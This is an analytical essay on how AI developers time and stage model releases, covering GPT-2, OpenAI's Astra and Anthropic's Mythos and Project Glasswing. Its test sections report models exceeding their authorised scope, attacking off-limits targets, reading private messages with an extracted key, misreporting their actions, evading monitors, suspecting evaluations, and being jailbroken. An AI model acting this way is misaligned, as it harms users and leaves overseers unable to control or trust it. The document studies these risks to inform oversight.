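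The AI Futures Project thinks a long gap between building a system and releasing it would leave the public and lawmakers unable to understand or respond to what was happening. It thinks the gap would also concentrate power and deprive outsiders of tools for safety research and for making better decisions. The author of the project's note on the subject believes that giving access only to selected partners would preserve some of the benefits of public release but lose most of them, and would have preferred Anthropic to release Mythos soon after training it. For systems that can fully or almost fully automate AI research, the author suggests public release before the company uses them for its own research.

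That would reverse the usual order, and it is risky for any system that could also help people make weapons. But the note exposes a weakness in Bostrom's advice. He expects part of the safety windfall to come from using the new system to speed up safety work, but this internal use gives a misaligned system an opportunity for sabotage.

### Attackers and rivals also gain from a release

The most obvious objection to the note is that a public release gives the system to criminals as well as defenders. The AI Futures Project accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It is unsure about the effect of delay over the next one to five years, and thinks delay is probably harmful over longer periods because society learns about dangers by dealing with systems that improve in small steps. One large jump in what the public can use might be worse than several small ones.

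Like van de Poel's case for introducing technology gradually, this argument works only for harms that people can survive. It would be wrong to release a system that could help start a pandemic just to learn how hospitals would cope. The note says that attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in hacking. It adds that refusing dangerous biological requests harms defenders less than refusing hacking requests does, so a company may be able to release a system without the dangerous biological ability.

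Release also helps rivals, who can use the system for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs. The note's author thinks this may be the biggest disadvantage of releasing early. It could lead to dangerous systems sooner and shrink the lead that a careful developer needs in order to pause. Companies can try to block such uses, as Anthropic has begun to do, but a rival may disguise its requests.

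Kokotajlo's reply that foreign governments will find out anyway addresses only part of this problem. A rival that learns from a spy that a system exists, or even what it can do, still can't use it. Publishing test results and a safety case therefore gives rivals much less than a public release would, while still informing voters and lawmakers about what the company has built.

### Which facts should decide the wait

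A developer should first establish who or what is likely to cause the harm. Withholding a system from outsiders directly helps prevent them from misusing it, but does little about harm from the system's own behaviour while hundreds of employees use it to write code and train its successor. If the system's behaviour is the main danger, the developer should also restrict internal use or stop it.

How long to wait also depends on whether the risk will fall in the meantime. For a system that finds software flaws, the developer can count how many serious flaws its partners have repaired and how many remain. For a system that sometimes deceives its users, the developer needs evidence that researchers understand the cause and are making progress. If the risk is not falling, waiting longer achieves nothing by itself. Bostrom's calculation may then favour an immediate launch, but a developer that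 cannot justify the risk to the people exposed to it should not release the system at all.

Delaying a release does less good if others will soon offer the same ability. If a comparable open model is two months away, holding a system back for a year prevents at most two months of misuse, because after that people could misuse the open model instead. The developer needs evidence for its forecast of when the other model will arrive.

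The harm from waiting depends on what people would lose and whether they could get it another way. A long delay in releasing a system that can cure a common cancer would lead to many deaths, but the company might prevent many of them by using the system for drug research itself or with a few hospitals. Delaying a slightly better office assistant would do much less harm.

Finally, the developer should consider how much outsiders will know in the meantime. A six-month delay is easier to defend if the developer has published what the system can do, lets independent researchers test it, and has stopped work on its successor. If the developer keeps the system secret and uses it to build a stronger one, then after the same six months the public may face a system that no outsider has examined.

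## Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can start with a few users, or with a weaker or more restricted version, and use the time before the next stage to decide whether to go further.

### What a developer can hold back, and why

| What changes from stage to stage | What people get first | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | A smaller, weaker version | GPT-2 in 2019 | A dangerous ability may appear only in the largest version |
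| User group | The full model, for staff or chosen outsiders only | Staff use of Astra before its release | Early users may behave differently from later ones |
| Function | The model without certain abilities or tools | Astra's advanced hacking functions | A user may split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts |
| Safeguard level | The model behind strict filters, which the developer later relaxes | Astra's settings at launch | Strict filters also stop legitimate work |

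A developer can release a model in stages to learn how people use it, to limit the harm from a fault while repairing it, or to give others time to prepare. These purposes can conflict. Learning about misuse requires users who resemble the general public, including some of the dishonest users a developer would exclude to limit harm. A trial with vetted security researchers may therefore go well and still reveal little about what criminals will try.

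As with staff use, a larger trial is more likely to reveal a rare fault but exposes more people to it. If a fault seriously harms one user in 50,000, a trial with 100,000 users has an 86% chance of revealing it and would harm two people on average. An immediate release to 10 million people would harm about 200.

A staged release helps others prepare only if the developer tells them what is coming and they have something useful to do in the meantime, such as repairing software or building tools to recognise machine-written text.

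A staged release matters most when a model is much more capable than anything already available and the developer's own tests may have missed something. If the model is only a small improvement, releasing it slowly may delay the benefits and protect hardly anyone.

### The release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it first published a version with only 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In May it also published samples of text from all four versions, so that other researchers could train programs to recognise them.

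OpenAI's partners studied the larger versions in the meantime, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports their results. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The average was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that they could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too unreliable to use on its own.

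The Cornell ratings were directly relevant to the decision to publish the full model in November, because most of the gain in credibility had come with the August version. The full model therefore added little to what propagandists could already download.

Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity. Others objected that the company was preventing academics from reproducing and checking its work. The delay also gave less protection than OpenAI had hoped, because in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

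By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This does not show that the delay prevented misuse, since GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, or OpenAI may not have noticed what they did with it. But the nine-month delay allowed time for measurements and a detector that would not otherwise have existed when the full model came out.

### From publishing weights to controlling access

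Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later argued that release is not a simple choice between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes six levels:

- fully closed, with no access for outsiders
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, through the developer's own website or app
- access through a programming interface, which lets customers build the model into their software
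- downloadable weights
- fully open, including the training data and code

More open releases let more people inspect and adapt a system, and they leave the developer with less power over everyone else but also less control over misuse.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) argues for the middle of this range. Shevlane proposes that developers let people use a system through an interface instead of giving them a copy. The developer can then restrict what people do with the system and prevent them from altering or copying it.

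Structured access made it possible to reverse a step in a staged release. A developer that hosts its model can, for example, withdraw a function that criminals have begun to exploit. Each step in the release of GPT-2, by contrast, was permanent because OpenAI published the weights, so the company could decide only about the sizes it had not yet released.

Publishing the weights is the last stage of a release. AINews reports that when Sam Altman postponed an OpenAI open model in 2025, he said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". The developer therefore has to judge in advance everything people may do with the weights, including with tools and training methods not yet invented. A good record under hosted access is only partly helpful for that judgement, because someone who runs a private copy is not subject to the filters that produced it.

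### How OpenAI staged Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and by 1 September it had concluded that the model had. Its experts had asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without giving it any ideas. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had a working attack after 29 hours, on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

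In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's rating was the more cautious interpretation of this evidence, and the right one for choosing safeguards.

OpenAI's staff used Astra before the public did. The model had to pass alignment tests before any internal use, and internal use was then restricted for a period before most staff had access. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, after delaying parts of its training and release to strengthen the safeguards.

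OpenAI limited advanced security work with Astra to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through a level of trusted access called Daybreak Blue. On tasks that required a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For accounts that looked risky, OpenAI applied stricter safeguards that also block most dual-use requests.

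The launch settings also put some of the burden on honest users. OpenAI expected its safeguards to disrupt users' work more at first than it ultimately intended. Axios reports that they could interrupt long tasks and work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface would stop. Starting with strict settings is reasonable because a company can relax a filter that proves too strict, but it cannot undo an attack that a loose filter let through.

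### What the tests of Astra can establish

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a hacking test | 56% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour in replayed staff tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. The gap between 59% and 91.5% is far too large to be chance, but the comparison favours Astra, because AI attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had also trained Astra to resist some of the same attackers. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, to check whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks.

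An attacker can also try again. If ten different prompts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a given request may nearly always fail or nearly always work. The test also left out the classifiers that screen requests in the public product, so the whole system should do better than the model alone. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company then took steps to block. The results therefore support the claim that Astra is much harder to misuse than its predecessor, though they cannot rule out that someone will find another way in.

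OpenAI based the test with off-limits targets on the Hugging Face intrusion. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test its models were taking when the intrusion happened, and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby system outside the task. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that system in more than half of the runs. Astra never attacked it, in either the original test or a later, slightly revised version.

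A result of zero is encouraging, but after 300 clean runs, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by the same rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections. The test also used only two kinds of planted target. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

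The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. In some, it offered malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra made such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did far better than its predecessor on a rather similar test by OpenAI, so neither result is a safe guide to how it will treat a target that nobody has tested it on.

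Both sets of results are also hard to interpret because Astra may have behaved differently when it suspected a test. It often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI does not know how much this affected its behaviour. The figures could overstate the danger if the model attacks only targets it knows to be fake, or understate it if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which ran the test with falsified data, found that at the highest setting Astra mentioned being under evaluation in about half of its samples. Apollo had three days for its work and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

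The replayed tasks came closer to real use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI models and had Astra continue them in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34. In one, a user had asked why some notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. The rate is low, but it would produce about 630 serious flags in a million tasks. OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently from its staff, so the rate among customers could be higher or lower.

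OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in public use, and can stop a task that looks dangerous. But Astra reveals less in its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The monitor runs at the same time as the model, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor intervenes. For some kinds of request, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the model.

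OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring partly because Astra had behaved better than its predecessor in alignment tests. The decision therefore depends more heavily on tests that the model may recognise. The evidence is good enough to support a hosted release with the most dangerous functions held back, but it would not have been good enough for publishing the weights, because OpenAI can still restrict a hosted model if the test results turn out to be wrong.

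### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. The company expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI cancelled the launch at the end of September. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, reports that the model had not met the company's safety standards.

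Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that one measured whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. The two faults are worse together, because a user can correct the damage if a model goes beyond its instructions and says so, but may not find out until much later if it also gives a false account.

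OpenAI had released Astra despite its Critical rating because it judged the safeguards and the model's behaviour good enough. It stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. Neither decision rested on ability alone, which is sensible because a model that deceives its users may do more harm than a slightly more skilled one that follows instructions.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor gives a developer a clear rule, but a weak one if the predecessor was bad. Astra passed partly by improving on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had broken into Hugging Face. As with open models, a developer also needs absolute limits, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions.

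A developer may also keep using a model after cancelling its launch. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, reports that OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. This research may help OpenAI understand what went wrong, but the staff doing it need containment suited to a model that has already overstepped its instructions.

### How a stage becomes a formality

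Once a company has announced a launch date, it has customers waiting and revenue in its forecasts, so a reviewer who wants to stop the launch must persuade colleagues to give up something they already expect. Rivals add to the pressure to launch. After OpenAI's August pause, Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up with different release schedules.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September, with GPT-6.1 Astra due the following month. This left little time to learn from each release, since problems that take several weeks to appear in one model could easily come to light after the launch of the next. Outside testers were also short of time, and AISI did not finish testing how well Astra could evade monitors during long tasks. A configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version of the safeguards on an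 earlier model, GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Releasing a model in stages protects the public much less if later reviewers rely on earlier ones. Suppose a dangerous fault has to pass four reviews, and each independently has a 50% chance of catching it. The fault gets through about 6% of the time. If the last three reviewers assume that the first would have caught any fault, and so each have only a 10% chance of catching it, it gets through about 36% of the time.

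A stage has become a formality if nobody can name a result that would stop the release. Other signs are that the company set the date of the next step before it had any results, or raised a limit after a model exceeded it. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI's last review before release was more than a formality, at least on that occasion. Cancelling it was probably easier than withdrawing a model already on sale, because no customer depended on it and OpenAI could keep selling its predecessor.

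### What to settle before each step

A developer should write down the purpose of each stage before it begins, because the purpose determines how long the stage should last. If the purpose is to learn how the model performs in use, the stage should last until enough people have used it for its faults to appear. If the purpose is to let others repair their software, the stage should last until they have made the most urgent repairs. A fixed number of weeks is easier to announce but may be too short or too long for either purpose.

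| Step | What to fix beforehand | Evidence that permits the next step | What should halt or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small outside group | Monitoring that works for every kind of access, and a tested way to cut it off | Independent testers have checked the final safeguards, and the developer can explain every serious incident | A serious incident with no known cause, or an intruder in a user's account |
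| The public, without the most dangerous functions | Limits on serious misbehaviour and successful jailbreaks | Rates stay below those limits with enough users to make the result meaningful | A jailbreak that works for many dangerous requests, or a failure of monitoring |
| Dangerous functions for more users | Rules on who qualifies, and time for likely targets to prepare | Little misuse in the first group, and repairs to the most exposed systems | Attacks that investigators trace to the new users |
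| Open weights | Tests on copies that skilled attackers have retrained | There is no later step | The developer can no longer halt or reverse the release |

The evidence must come from the version that people will use, so the developer should run new tests after relaxing a filter, just as it would after retraining the model. The developer should also treat missing evidence as a reason to wait, and should not count a test as passed if outside researchers could not finish it.

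A developer can halt all or part of a release, depending on what has gone wrong. If one customer misuses the model, the developer can close that account. If a jailbreak spreads, the developer can switch off the affected function while working on a repair. If the model itself acts against its users' instructions and the developer does not know why, restricting a few users will not help, and the developer should return everyone to the previous version.

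The developer needs to prepare for having to withdraw the new model suddenly by keeping the earlier model running and telling customers that they may be switched back to it without notice. Otherwise, the withdrawal could seriously harm a hospital or power company that has built its work around the new model, and the developer would have a strong reason to leave a dangerous model in use.

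## Giving defenders access first

A developer whose model can find software flaws can give it to the people who maintain the software before anyone else. The maintainers can then repair flaws while attackers are still using weaker tools. Once users install a repair, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw against them, so early access can protect people who never use the model. This is the main argument for sharing a dual-use model with selected users instead of releasing it to everyone or keeping it internal.

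The argument for giving defenders access first is that they have to find and repair every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that is still unrepaired. A head start of a few months is therefore very valuable to defenders. It is worth much less if they find flaws faster than they can repair them, or if attackers soon get a similar model elsewhere.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after its staff began using an early version. The company claimed that only the most skilled human researchers were better than the model at finding and exploiting software flaws (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's maintainers do not yet know about. One of them, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old, according to Particle.news'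 *Anthropic Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and $4 million in donations to groups that work on open-source security.

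Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the partners had soon found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

How long the public waited depends on what counts as access. On 2 June Anthropic was still not ready for a general release, because it did not have good enough safeguards against misuse and, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. It then released the Fable models, which have Mythos-level abilities but block or limit risky uses. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* mentioned Fable 5 in June, so ordinary customers probably waited two to three months, not counting a suspension that the US government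 later ordered.

Eight months after the first announcement, the full hacking ability is still not public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use the newest version. A temporary head start has become a lasting division between vetted users and everyone else, much like the one OpenAI made for Astra's advanced hacking functions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Hacking ability also spreads quickly among a single company's models. On a test of rediscovering known flaws, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% without safeguards, slightly more than the restricted Mythos 5.1.

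Each new partner also creates more ways for someone outside the approved group to get in. For example, if 200 organisations each gave 50 people access, and thieves or dishonest staff misused one account in 5,000 each year, there would be two cases a year. By default, Anthropic stores what Mythos users send and receive for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some security customers who were already exempt from storage can stay exempt for now, which protects their secrets but would make a stolen account harder to investigate.

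### Gans's model of a head start

*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an economic model to work out how a head start for defenders should be combined with legal liability. In the model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw to break in.

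Gans's analysis covers two policy choices: how long the bank can use the AI before the attacker can, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for. In practice a developer would often make the first choice, and legislators or courts the second. Gans considers them together because each affects how well the other works.

Liability determines how hard the bank works during its head start. Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, even with a head start. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws will hurry to find one first, so the bank's extra spending on defence may exceed the harm it prevents.

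The attacker cannot hurry while only the bank has the AI. The best level of liability therefore never falls as the head start gets longer. If the bank's software has few flaws to begin with, full liability is best once the head start is long enough.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, not from Gans's paper. A bank's software has one serious flaw, and a breach would cost the bank and its customers 100 in total. If everybody gets the AI at once, an attacker has a 50% chance of finding the flaw first. The bank can spend 8 on an extra search, which lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. If the attacker expects this and hurries, the chance rises by 10 points.

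A bank liable for all the harm will pay for the extra search, since it saves 15 for a cost of 8. The attacker hurries, the chance of a breach falls only to 45%, and the total expected cost is 53. A bank liable for half the harm would save only 7.5, so it does not pay for the search. The attacker then has no reason to hurry, and the total expected cost is 50.

Now suppose the bank gets the AI three months early. In that time, an ordinary search has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, and the extra search raises this to 60%. If the bank misses the flaw, the attacker again has a 50% chance of finding it first. The extra search lowers the chance of a breach from 35% to 20%, and the attacker can do nothing to offset this. The bank pays for the extra search only if it is fully liable, because under half liability the search would again save it just 7.5. Once the attacker has the AI too, a second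 extra search would save the bank only 6, so the bank doesn't pay for one and the attacker has no need to hurry.

| Expected cost of breaches and extra defence | Bank liable for half the harm | Bank liable for all the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the AI at once | 50 | 53 |
| The bank gets it three months early | 35 | 28 |

The delay also keeps other people from using the AI. Suppose that waiting three months reduces the AI's value to them by a tenth. If its full value to them is below about 31, the best policy is to withhold the AI from everybody. Between 31 and 220, the best policy is to give the bank a head start and make it fully liable. Above 220, the best policy is to release the AI immediately with half liability. Gans reaches the same general conclusion, that the case for a shorter head start and weaker liability gets stronger as wide access becomes more valuable.

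Waiting can also help a regulator learn how harmful a system is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator who can put a system through a limited trial and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. Gans's bank, by contrast, gains from waiting even if nobody learns anything new about the AI, as long as it uses the time to repair its software.

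### How many flaws defenders have repaired

Anthropic reports many of the flaws it finds in open-source software to the maintainers and tracks them in a public ledger. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, reviewed the ledger in November. The table gives his figures as reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

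| Anthropic's findings on 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, most of them not yet in the ledger | 37,966 |
| Listed in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those, duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Of those, waiting for Anthropic to report them | 193 |
| Of those, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those, marked fixed | 217 |

Progress was also slow. In the eight weeks before the November update, the company added 11,813 findings but only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

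Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's dashboard and found the review too harsh. Maintainers had published repairs for 629 flaws, but the ledger marked only 217 of these as fixed. The ledger also omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. It is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, though it is the only part of the programme that outsiders can count.

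Even 629 repairs would cover only 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers. At the average pace of the first seven months, about 90 a month, repairing the rest would take another four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, since many reports were recent and some will prove to be minor or wrong. But in June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

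People cannot check findings as fast as AI produces them. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of 34 reports on curl that VulnCheck counted, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine still needed assessment. Sending unchecked reports shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to maintainers, some of whom are volunteers.

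It is harder to say whether the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck linked 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders repaired the flaws in time. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that other people found would help distinguish the two explanations.

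Starting in 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before disclosing a serious flaw and 45 days before disclosing others, down from 90 (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) explains that Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. The shorter deadline is reasonable for a company with a security team, but a volunteer maintainer with dozens of reports may miss it, and publishing the flaw would then help attackers.

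Gans's model does not account for these results, because it assumes that the bank repairs whatever it finds. Gans concludes that if AI makes both sides better at searching, a head start becomes worthwhile in more situations but need not last longer. That may not hold if searching gets faster and repairing does not. Making volunteers liable for breaches would not help much either, since they might abandon their projects. Liability would work better for companies that sell products containing the volunteers' code, because they can pay for repairs. Anthropic's spending commitments are similarly unbalanced, with up to 25 times as much promised for using the model as for donations to open-source security groups.

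### What attackers can use in the meantime

A head start also depends on attackers having nothing comparable. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in the same month as the Mythos announcement, objected to limiting such models to a very small number of approved partners. Criminals can do harm with mid-range models because many organisations run outdated software or install security updates late. These organisations need help fixing known flaws more than they need help finding new ones.

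OpenAI's objection applies especially to cheap open models, which nobody can withdraw. Weaker models also improve quickly. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter of 27 August in which more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

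By early December, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser was writing of "a wave of cyberattacks". *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) does not blame the wave on open models. More attacks would not by themselves prove that Glasswing failed. If attackers mostly use known flaws, withholding Mythos makes little difference to them, but it still delays attacks that depend on flaws nobody else has found.

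### Who got early access and who stayed exposed

All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and most are very large companies. Anthropic had a good reason to start with them, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations that joined in June, an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

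Choosing partners this way protects the most people per partner, but it can leave the most vulnerable without help. A small hospital may have old equipment whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, or custom software that no partner will check. It could even be worse off for a while, because attackers can compare a repaired program with the old version to find the flaw, then exploit it in organisations that are slow to install the update.

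Early access also has commercial value. JPMorganChase could search its systems months before a smaller bank, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security firms that did not get the model. This advantage may be an unavoidable side effect of protecting the public, but Anthropic could reduce it by publishing the criteria for access, admitting any competitor that meets them, and asking partners to share what they learn.

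Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. In June, roughly 200 organisations had access or an invitation, at most about one in a thousand of those. Many of the others could not use the model even if they had it. OpenAI observes that small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff, and plans to reach them through intermediaries such as companies that manage security for others. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic has taken a similar approach for industrial equipment, working through 11 firms.

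Anthropic has also widened direct access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that in October the company merged Glasswing with its programme for verifying security professionals and created three levels of access. The price has fallen from $25 to $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text). The lower price helps smaller firms, but they still have to pay engineers to make the repairs.

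Access also varied by country. The June expansion reached more than 15 countries, but when Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the government suspension, it began with a set of US organisations. OpenAI intends to extend its programme to "trusted democratic allies". Countries outside that group also have hospitals and power stations to protect, and their citizens did not choose their governments' alliances. Giving those governments the model might help an attacker, but the developer could instead protect the public by reporting flaws to the companies that supply the countries' infrastructure.

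### Whether biology has a comparable window

Developers use trusted access in biology as well. Anthropic lets vetted life scientists use Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. The case for early access is different here because nobody can patch the human body like a program. If a model reveals a way to make a virus more dangerous, defenders may need a new vaccine, and testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to millions of people can take far longer than updating software.

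Early access could still help with some defences. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. With a capable model, such a company could look for dangerous sequences that its screening would miss and fix the screening before others got the model. This is the closest equivalent to Glasswing. The company would know when it had fixed the gaps it found, so the developer could wait for those fixes before starting the next stage of release.

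Most uses of a model like GPT-Rosalind have no such end point. Designing a new drug with it is valuable but does not remove a weakness that an attacker could exploit. After six months of early access, the world may have better medicines but be just as exposed to a new pathogen, in which case releasing the dangerous functions to everyone would be no safer than at the start. Trusted access in biology is therefore closer to a permanent licence than to a head start, and developers should justify it as a permanent licence. It should be open to any qualified laboratory, including those in poorer countries, because a later, wider release may never happen.

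### The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld

Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so fixing them means replacing the method, which can take years.

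The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding how and exactly when they found the weaknesses. They did disclose that the weaknesses are absent from the new "post-quantum" standards, which NIST, the US standards agency, chose to withstand quantum computers. A bank therefore knows which standards to move to, while an attacker learns little about where to look for the weaknesses.

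However, the secrecy also harms defenders. A bank that does not know which of its systems are weak cannot replace those first. Anthropic and OpenAI do know, and they have moved up their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that this knowledge is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies could reduce the unfairness by confidentially telling the operators of critical systems what to replace first.

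Vague warnings can also cause alarm. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. But *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge how bad the problem was, while cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

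Anthropic does publish some attacks. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so other researchers could learn from them at little risk. Withholding an attack on a method that millions of people rely on is consistent with publishing these, as long as the company releases the details once most of those people have moved to something safer.

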